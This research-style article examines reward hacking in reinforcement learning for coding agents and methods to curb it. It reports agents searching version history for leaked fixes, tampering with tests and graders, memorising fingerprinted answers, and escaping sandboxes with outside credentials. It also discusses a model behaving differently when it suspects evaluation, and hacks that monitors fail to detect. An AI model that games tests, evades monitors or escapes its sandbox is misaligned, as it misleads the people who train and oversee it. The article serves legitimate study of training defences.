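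Some searches for the answer were highly rewarded. After the researchers removed future commits from the repositories in OpenSWE, a set of software tasks, 24 of 66 sessions in one audit downloaded the repository or the official fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. An agent that found nothing in the version history could still benefit from searching elsewhere. Because the probing in Avalon-M1's environments happened during training with many loopholes, some of which the researchers closed along the way, it can't show that interest persists when it isn't rewarded.

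### Fewer sandbox escapes in newer Claude models

Behaviour of a similar kind has become much rarer between versions of Anthropic's Claude models. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Anthropic counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

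| Model | Scenarios in which it did so |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

A model that uses a stolen credential to complete a task is as ready to go outside the task as one that probes the grader, even if the credential doesn't lead to the grader. The decline from 39% to 3.1% shows that a developer can produce a capable model that rarely does this, even when refusing usually means failing the task.

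Help Net Security gives no cause for the drop. Anthropic might have fixed loopholes in its training environments, penalised escapes, or taught the model to respect the limits of its task, and these would affect a neutral probe very differently. Only the first would mean that hacks stopped earning reward. The figures also describe finished models, so they can't show when during training the behaviour declined.

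Mythos 5.2 may also have stayed inside partly because it recognised the test. It said more often than other recent Claude models did that it suspected it was being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. A model that thinks someone is checking whether it will escape has a reason to stay inside that it might not have elsewhere. The increased suspicion doesn't establish that this happened, but it makes the test weaker evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary use.

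### Reflex or pursuit of reward

Researchers and users disagreed during 2026 about what kind of habit such training leaves behind. Some thought much of the unwanted behaviour in ordinary use is a reflex, meaning the model repeats an action that used to earn reward, whether or not it can work. Others thought the model works out what a grader would reward and adapts its behaviour to that. Which view is right affects what would happen to a probe after it stopped earning reward.

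Defenders of the reflex view point to verbal habits that models keep after being corrected. A model can agree with a user that a phrase is annoying, explain why, and then use it again. If it were trying to please that user, it should stop. The equivalent for a grader probe would be an agent that starts every session with the command that exposed the answers in its training sandbox, even on computers that don't have the directory where those answers were stored.

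They also argue from models' everyday usefulness, since an agent that treated every request as a test would waste much of its time looking for a nonexistent answer key. METR, which evaluates AI models, could not give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a meaningful score on its task-length benchmark because the model cheated so often. But a regular user reported almost never seeing it cheat in practical programming work. On this view, models pursue reward flexibly in tasks that look like graded exercises, while their unwanted habits elsewhere are mostly reflexes.

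Critics reply that one person's experience is weak evidence, and that other users regularly see models cheat in ordinary coding. They also point to experiments such as the one by Højmark and colleagues, who instilled contrasting beliefs about graders in models to measure reward-seeking. The other side accepts that models can adapt to their beliefs about what a grader rewards, so the disagreement is mainly about how much of the behaviour outside graded tasks this explains.

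The o3 results give each side some support. Metagaming depended on the incentive in the two versions of the question-answering test, which is hard to explain as a fixed reflex. But metagaming was rare in deployment. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations sampled from its internal coding traffic and about 0.03% of model turns sampled from ChatGPT. These rates can't be compared with each other because they come from different models and use different units, but they suggest that whatever produces metagaming in tests seldom appears in written reasoning during normal use.

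One of Avalon-M1's agents provides a clearer example of adaptation. Its task was to write a C compiler, and the environment checked for stored answers by changing the names and spacing in the test programs. The agent stored the answers under a fingerprint that ignored both. Its table matched all 518 altered programs and earned a score of 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. This required much more than repeating a familiar command. But the agent was in a graded environment that rewarded the hack, and both sides expect agents to pursue reward there.

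Some participants doubt that there is a sharp boundary between reflex and deliberate pursuit. Training on more varied tasks could make a reflex sensitive to more features of the situation, until it behaved almost like deliberate pursuit. A model can also take many features into account without mentioning them in its reasoning, so a lack of written planning doesn't prove that an action is automatic.

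An experiment could separate the two accounts by changing what the model learns about its grader and keeping the task the same. For the date-parser agent, the predictions would look like this:

| What the agent learns at the start | If the search is a reflex | If the model is pursuing reward |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are in a local directory that it can edit | It searches | It searches, and may edit them |
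| A separate machine runs a protected copy of the tests | It searches as often as before | It stops, or looks for a way to reach that machine |
| A language model will grade only its closing message | It searches as often as before | It puts more effort into the message |
| Nobody will grade the work | It searches as often as before | It stops |

The test would work only if the model treated what it was told as true. Otherwise, it might keep searching in all four cases, and the searching would look like habit. The researchers could check this by prompting the model to predict how its work would be scored. They would also need descriptions that had not appeared in training, because the model could have learned a separate response to each familiar one.

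Repeating the comparison after long training without loopholes would address the original question. A reflex should fade only as fast as training selects against it and, once rare, should stay rare when a later task offers an editable test file. A reward-seeking model might stop searching as soon as it learned that the tests were protected, and resume as soon as it learned otherwise.

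## Which training changes withhold credit from probes?

Ordinary outcome-based training gives a neutral probe an expected update of zero, so a trainer who wants fewer probes has to change the training setup. The trainer can close the loopholes that let probing lead to higher reward, lower the score of episodes that contain a hack, remove credit from particular tokens, or confine the update to parameters that can be removed later. These changes have very different effects on the date-parser episode, in which the agent probes and then fixes the bug honestly.

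### Closing loopholes

Before training MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi removed build logs, leftover patches and compiled files that could reveal a solution. It also cut off each repository's history at the assigned commit and restricted network access. A separate "hack agent" then looked for remaining exploits and found many that Xiaomi had not seen during training. Xiaomi repeated the clean-up until the agent could no longer exploit any environment.

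Xiaomi lists five typical shortcuts from its repository-repair tasks. In four of them, the model obtains a published fix, for example by installing a newer release and reading its source. In the fifth, from a task on the documentation tool Sphinx, the model reasoned that a later version had probably fixed the bug and listed the available versions. Xiaomi calls this a precursor to copying the solution, since the list doesn't contain the fix. If the network is closed, the command fails and the model has to fix the bug itself.

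Closing the loophole therefore removes the benefit of searching for it without penalizing the search. In the earlier notation, $s_1-s_0$ falls from a positive number to about zero, and the probing rate stays near the level it had already reached. Closing the loophole halfway through training won't undo the habit, though closing it before training can prevent the habit from spreading.

Measurements in *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) fit this account. The team removed later commits from the repositories and disabled network access where tasks didn't need it, then compared the pass rates of a Qwen model's rollouts with and without particular behaviours. The overall pass rate was 60.0%.

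| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the evaluation program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a solution file or patch | 4.3% | 72.3% |

After the hardening, tampering was associated with failure, and only the last two behaviours were associated with success. The low pass rates don't prove that tampering caused the failures, because an agent may tamper when it is already stuck. In more than a fifth of rollouts, the agent still searched the history, although it no longer contained the fix.

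Some trainers block forbidden commands as the agent issues them. IQuest Research's *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on an open-weight coding agent, describes blocking rules that return an explicit message and let the agent continue. If the agent then solves the task, outcome credit reinforces the blocked command along with the solution. But the block identifies exactly which command was forbidden, so a trainer could withhold credit from it.

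Xiaomi also tried to make cheating rarer before reinforcement learning began. It collected episodes in which early models had cheated, had the model reconsider the faulty reasoning, and continued each episode from the corrected turn. It added these examples to mid-training, the stage between pre-training and post-training, and reports that they improved alignment but gives no figures. This carries some risk because the original error is still recognisable in the text, and GPT-4o-mini hacked more after fine-tuning on honest answers whose reasoning discussed cheating. In Xiaomi's examples, however, the model explicitly rejects the shortcut.

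### Scoring hacks zero or leaving them out

Developers handle hacks that get through in different ways. Xiaomi has a language-model grader inspect every rollout in a group. When the grader confirms that a solution depended on an external or leaked answer, it resets the reward to zero, and the trainer recalculates the group's advantages. The company Reflection describes a similar rule in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A judge examines rollouts that pass the tests, and a flagged rollout loses its correctness reward but keeps its length penalty, so it earns the same reward as a failed rollout of the same length. IQuest Research instead excludes confirmed hacking trajectories from training.

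Under Xiaomi's and Reflection's rules, an honest fix normally keeps its full reward even if the model first searched for a leaked answer and found nothing. Xiaomi requires evidence that the solution depended on the leaked answer before withholding credit. Reflection shows its judge only the final patch, which doesn't reveal whether the model searched. Reflection also monitors the model's reasoning for signs that it intends to hack, but deliberately doesn't train against them.

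A zero score for copying can still discourage the search indirectly if the search sometimes leads to copying. Suppose a model passes half of its honest attempts. When it lists the available versions, it goes on to copy a published fix in a quarter of the rollouts and returns to honest work in the rest. A copied fix always passes the tests, but the grader detects 80% of the copies and scores them zero.

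| Treatment | Pass rate after a search | Difference from not searching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | +12.5 points |
| Exclude detected copies | 53.1% | +3.1 points |
| Score detected copies zero | 42.5% | −7.5 points |
| Close the loophole | 50% | 0 |

Scoring the copies zero works here because copying replaces an honest attempt that would have passed half the time. If $c$ is the share of searches that lead to copying, $d$ the share of copies that the grader detects, and $p$ the honest pass rate, searching changes the expected score by $c(1-d-p)$. Training discourages the search only if $d$ is greater than $1-p$. The grader therefore has to detect more than half of the copies on a task that the model honestly passes half the time, and more than 90% on a task that it passes a tenth of the time.

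Excluding detected copies can't discourage the search in this example. With a perfect detector, exclusion would neither encourage nor discourage the search, and every copy the detector misses makes searching look more successful. Exclusion does worse when a hack attempt appears alongside an honest solution, as with the test overrides, because the attempts that remain after exclusion are then mostly in correct answers.

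IQuest Research's audit covers commands and tool outputs as well as the submitted code, so it could detect failed attempts at reward hacking. If IQuest Research excluded every rollout with an attempt from training, even those that solved the task honestly, the attempts would be neither rewarded nor penalized, and their rate would stay about the same. Its outline of reinforcement learning also lists penalties for reward hacking, so it may not rely on exclusion alone.

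As the last row of the table shows, once good clean-up stops a search from leading to a copied fix, a zero score for copying no longer counts against the search. Closing loopholes is still worthwhile, because an open one encourages searching whenever detection is too weak. But a trainer can prevent nearly all successful hacks and still have a model that looks for them. Xiaomi reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout training for both of its models, but this figure excludes unsuccessful version searches.

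### Taking credit away from particular tokens

A more direct method is to leave the episode's reward alone and change the advantage of the tokens that make up the probe. Xiaomi has a rule of this kind. Let $h_{i,t}=1$ for a flagged token and 0 for any other, and let $A_i$ be the advantage of the whole rollout. The new advantage of each token is

$$\widetilde A_{i,t}=\begin{cases}\alpha\,(1-h_{i,t})\,A_i & \text{if } A_i>0,\\[2pt] \big[\beta\,(1-h_{i,t})+\kappa\,h_{i,t}\big]A_i & \text{if } A_i<0.\end{cases}$$

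Flagged tokens get no credit in a successful rollout and a larger penalty in a failed one, scaled by $\kappa > 1$. The factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ adjust the remaining tokens' advantages so that the batch's total positive and total negative advantage stay the same, unless the factors reach preset limits. Xiaomi keeps these totals constant because too much negative advantage can make the model's choices increasingly random.

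Suppose every rollout has an advantage of +0.5 or −0.5, $\kappa=2$, and flagged tokens account for 5% of the positive total and 10% of the negative total. Then $\alpha=1+0.05/0.95\approx1.053$ and $\beta=1-0.10/0.90\approx0.889$.

| Token | Ordinary advantage | Advantage under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, in a success | +0.5 | 0 |
| Other, in a success | +0.5 | +0.526 |
| Flagged, in a failure | −0.5 | −1.0 |
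| Other, in a failure | −0.5 | −0.444 |

Xiaomi applies the rule to format violations and faulty tool calls, such as invalid tool names or malformed arguments. It doesn't report extending the rule to grader probes.

The effect on a neutral probe would be large. If half of the rollouts pass, the probe's average advantage is −0.5, while the tokens the model writes instead of probing average +0.04. At a probing rate of 10%, the expected push on the log-odds of probing is about −0.049, which is 54 times the push against a probe that lowers the pass rate by one percentage point. With the step size used earlier, the probing rate would halve in about 20 updates instead of 1,000.

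About half of this pressure comes from the larger penalty in failures. If $\kappa$ were 1, the probe's average advantage would still be −0.25, because the probe would get no credit in successes to offset the ordinary penalty in failures. In the date-parser episode, the rule would only withhold credit from the search and the override. It would have no effect on a task where every rollout passes, because all the advantages there are zero.

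The flag also has to cover the right tokens. In the Sphinx case, before running the command, the model wrote that it should look for the fix in a later version. If the trainer flags only the command, the sentence that led to it still gets +0.526 in a successful rollout, and a model that writes such sentences more often will probably run more searches. Flagging the reasoning as well would withhold that credit, but it would also put direct pressure on the reasoning, which Reflection avoids.

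Several other projects adjust credit within the episode. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific agent model, describes "process weights" that decide whether an intermediate behaviour in a successful session gets positive credit. The weights target behaviours such as invalid or repeated tool calls and unnecessary recovery attempts. *TRIAGE* (2026) labels segments of a rollout by role and says that a harmful segment should not inherit credit from a successful outcome. One role is exploration, so a fruitless search for tests might keep its credit if the labeller classed it as ordinary exploration.

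The Qwen Team has used a monitor that checks the full trajectory for shortcut patterns, such as searching for the original pull request, which contained the official fix. When a rollout matches a high-risk pattern, the trainer applies a token-level penalty that lowers the reward for the shortcut. A reviewing agent regularly inspects new trajectories, and the team adds any recurring shortcuts to the monitor's list of patterns.

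The averages over three sets of software tasks were as follows:

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no monitored behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, with monitored behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Failed, with monitored behaviour | 9.2% | 0.8% |

The last row, calculated from the team's other figures, is the closest of the three to a count of unsuccessful attempts, which became about twelve times rarer. The second row combines copied fixes with honest fixes that followed an unnecessary search, so it can't show how common those honest fixes were. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, as one would expect if some of the earlier passes had depended on shortcuts.

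These changes are much larger than chance drift would cause in a neutral probe. But the penalty and the measurement both came from the same monitor, so the figures show a decline in the behaviours on its list and not necessarily in others.

### Judging how the agent worked

A trainer can also compare successful rollouts with each other. For some coding tasks with high pass rates, Xiaomi has an agent study several earlier attempts and write a list of criteria for the task. A grader then gives each new rollout one score for the quality of its solution and another for how the agent worked. The final reward is the test result, 1 or 0, multiplied by both scores.

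A failed rollout still gets zero, but two that pass can now get different rewards. Suppose all 16 rollouts in a group pass with a solution score of 0.9, but four of them also searched for the hidden tests, which lowers their behaviour score from 1 to 0.8. Those four get a reward of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and an advantage of −0.135, while the other 12 get an advantage of +0.045. Training therefore discourages the search even when every rollout passes, which neither pass/fail rewards nor the token-level rule can do.

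This works only if the criteria count a search for hidden tests as a fault. Xiaomi's examples of good behaviour are gathering relevant evidence and checking the effects of changes, and a grader could mistake such a search for gathering evidence. Rewarding good conduct can also encourage useless actions that only look good. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes an agent that reruns the same test several times to satisfy a requirement for repeated attempts at a fix. To prevent this, it scores each tool call separately, giving −1 for listed patterns such as repetition and commands that do nothing, and 0 for everything else. The score is never positive, so the agent can't earn reward from it by making calls just for show.

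For its other coding tasks, Xiaomi relies mainly on a method from *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026). A grader ranks the passing rollouts and assigns each a quality factor $f_i$ between 0 and 1. The trainer multiplies each positive advantage by its factor, then scales all the positive advantages up to restore their original total.

In the earlier group of eight, a neutral probe appeared in four rollouts, two of which passed, and its total credit was zero. Suppose the group's four passes each have an advantage of +0.5 and its failures −0.5, and the grader gives the two passes with a probe a factor of 0.5. After rescaling, those two passes get +0.33 each and the other two get +0.67 each. The probe still gets positive credit in its successful rollouts, but its total credit is now −0.33.

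However, Xiaomi's grader would not usually make that distinction. It reads the full trajectories, but its five ranking criteria concern the solution: the approach, the precision of the implementation, the size of the change, side effects, and consistency with the codebase. A rollout that listed package versions and then wrote an excellent patch could rank first. Listing the versions would then get more credit than under plain GRPO.

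The method seems to affect habits visible in the patch. Xiaomi audited models from coding runs with and without this online grading. Models trained without it increasingly swallowed errors, relaxed validation and changed configuration specifically for the evaluation, while those trained with it tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the request. Xiaomi gives no counts. The growth of these workarounds also doesn't show that neutral probes spread, because the workarounds were meant to raise the chance of passing. But changing configuration for the evaluation is close to a hack attempt, and the ranking gave the model a reason to avoid it even when the tests passed.

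Grading of this kind is expensive. Xiaomi spent about \$330,000 on all grading, or 12.7% of the \$2.6 million it spent on reinforcement learning for the larger model.

### Learning the hack in removable parameters

Gradient routing leaves the reward unchanged and controls which parameters a flagged rollout updates. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) add two sets of new neurons to a frozen model, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter. Unflagged rollouts update both adapters. Flagged rollouts update only the forget adapter, at double strength, and the researchers remove that adapter after training. Because the model must then work with only the retain adapter, they also train it with only that adapter on a separate set of tasks.

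They tested the method on Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model returns both its solution and the test that will check it, so it can edit the test. The monitor recognised only one kind of hack, a test that always passes. Before this training, the model hacked in 4.7% of answers.

With a penalty, the detected hack disappeared, but the model learned another kind and used it in about 26% of answers. With gradient routing, up to 38% of answers contained a hack during training, and 1.6% did after the researchers removed the forget adapter. The model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before on a version of the task that made hacking impossible. Adding the same adapters without routing left hacking at about 22%, so removing spare neurons was not enough. But when only half of the prompts allowed hacks, inoculation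 prompting, which adds a special instruction during training and drops it afterwards, did as well as gradient routing.

Ward and colleagues compared routing with penalties and filtering (another name for screening) in six small environments, using a model with 135 million parameters. Penalties and filtering nearly eliminated the hacks that the monitor could detect but left high rates of hacks it couldn't detect. Routing led to the least hacking overall and still improved the model's performance on the intended tasks. The researchers chose environments and monitors for which penalties would fail, so the comparison doesn't show how often penalties fail in practice.

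A larger test used supervised fine-tuning on coding trajectories, half of which contained hacks. The researchers labelled a fifth of the hacks and trained Qwen3-32B with routing. When a prompt told the models to find a way around each task, the model trained with routing hacked in none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on hack-free data hacked in about 30%. Without the prompt, the hacking rate was below about 5% for most methods. Each method had only one training run.

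Whether the retained parameters learn from a probe in an honest success depends on what the monitor flags. If it flags the date-parser episode because of the override, the retained parameters learn from neither the override nor the leap-year fix. If it flags only successful hacks, the episode updates both adapters, and the override gets its usual credit. The retained parameters would then learn from the same selection of rollouts as under screening, which favours attempts in correct answers. The forget adapter might weaken this effect, because it already makes overrides likely while both adapters are active, leaving less for the retained parameters to learn. Ward and colleagues consider this possible but have little direct evidence for it.

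Their hack rates don't settle the question, because a solution counts as legitimate if it passes both the model's own test and a separate one. A correct solution can therefore count as legitimate even if the model unnecessarily edited its own test.

The method can also lose useful skills. If the model hacks every time during training, it produces no honest solutions to learn from. Because unflagged rollouts update both adapters, removing the forget adapter may also remove some of what the model learned about the real task.

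### False alarms and the size of the penalty

All of these methods except closing loopholes need a way to recognise probes, and detecting a rare behaviour produces many false alarms. If 1% of rollouts contain a probe, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the other rollouts, about 85% of the flagged rollouts contain no probe.

Under exclusion or a zero score, a false alarm affects the whole rollout. Under the token-level rule, it mainly affects the flagged step, but it can do lasting damage if that step was useful, because flagged tokens never get positive credit. For example, a detector that mistook running the visible tests for probing would discourage agents from testing their work, however much testing helped them.

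Detector errors measurably affected coding skill in the experiments with test overrides. Wong and colleagues compared several language models as judges. The judges did about equally well on a fixed set of answers before training, but the more capable ones tended to keep more of their accuracy during training. Models trained with penalties from GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% when Qwen3 235B was the judge. No method they tried fully prevented hacking without losing some performance.

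Light penalties also did nothing to stop the hacking in that study, but they had to outweigh an override that earned full marks for wrong solutions. A neutral probe earns nothing, so a much smaller penalty should be enough once the loopholes are closed. Suppose the trainer deducts 0.05 from the reward of each flagged rollout, and the detector catches 80% of probes and wrongly flags 5% of other rollouts. The average deduction is then 0.04 for rollouts that probe and 0.0025 for those that don't. The difference is nearly four times the reward lost to a probe that lowers the pass rate by one percentage point, and honest work loses very little. Any penalty tied to a detector favours behaviour the detector misses, and keeping the deduction small limits this effect.

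Trainers could reduce false alarms by planting something that no honest solution needs. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid files with the correct answers in a simulated file system that models could browse while playing puzzle games. A program flagged every read of these files, without having to judge the model's intent or whether it used the answer. Across twelve models, an average of 12.7% of trajectories contained such a read, and the rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 56.3%.

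Roth and colleagues built these environments to evaluate models, and their hidden files help an agent win. For training, a file with a useless answer would be safer, because reading it would be a neutral probe that the trainer could label exactly. The trainer could then withhold credit from the command that opened the file and leave credit for the rest of the episode unchanged. This would catch only probes that reach the planted file. The trainer would also have to vary the file's name and location, or the model could learn to avoid it.
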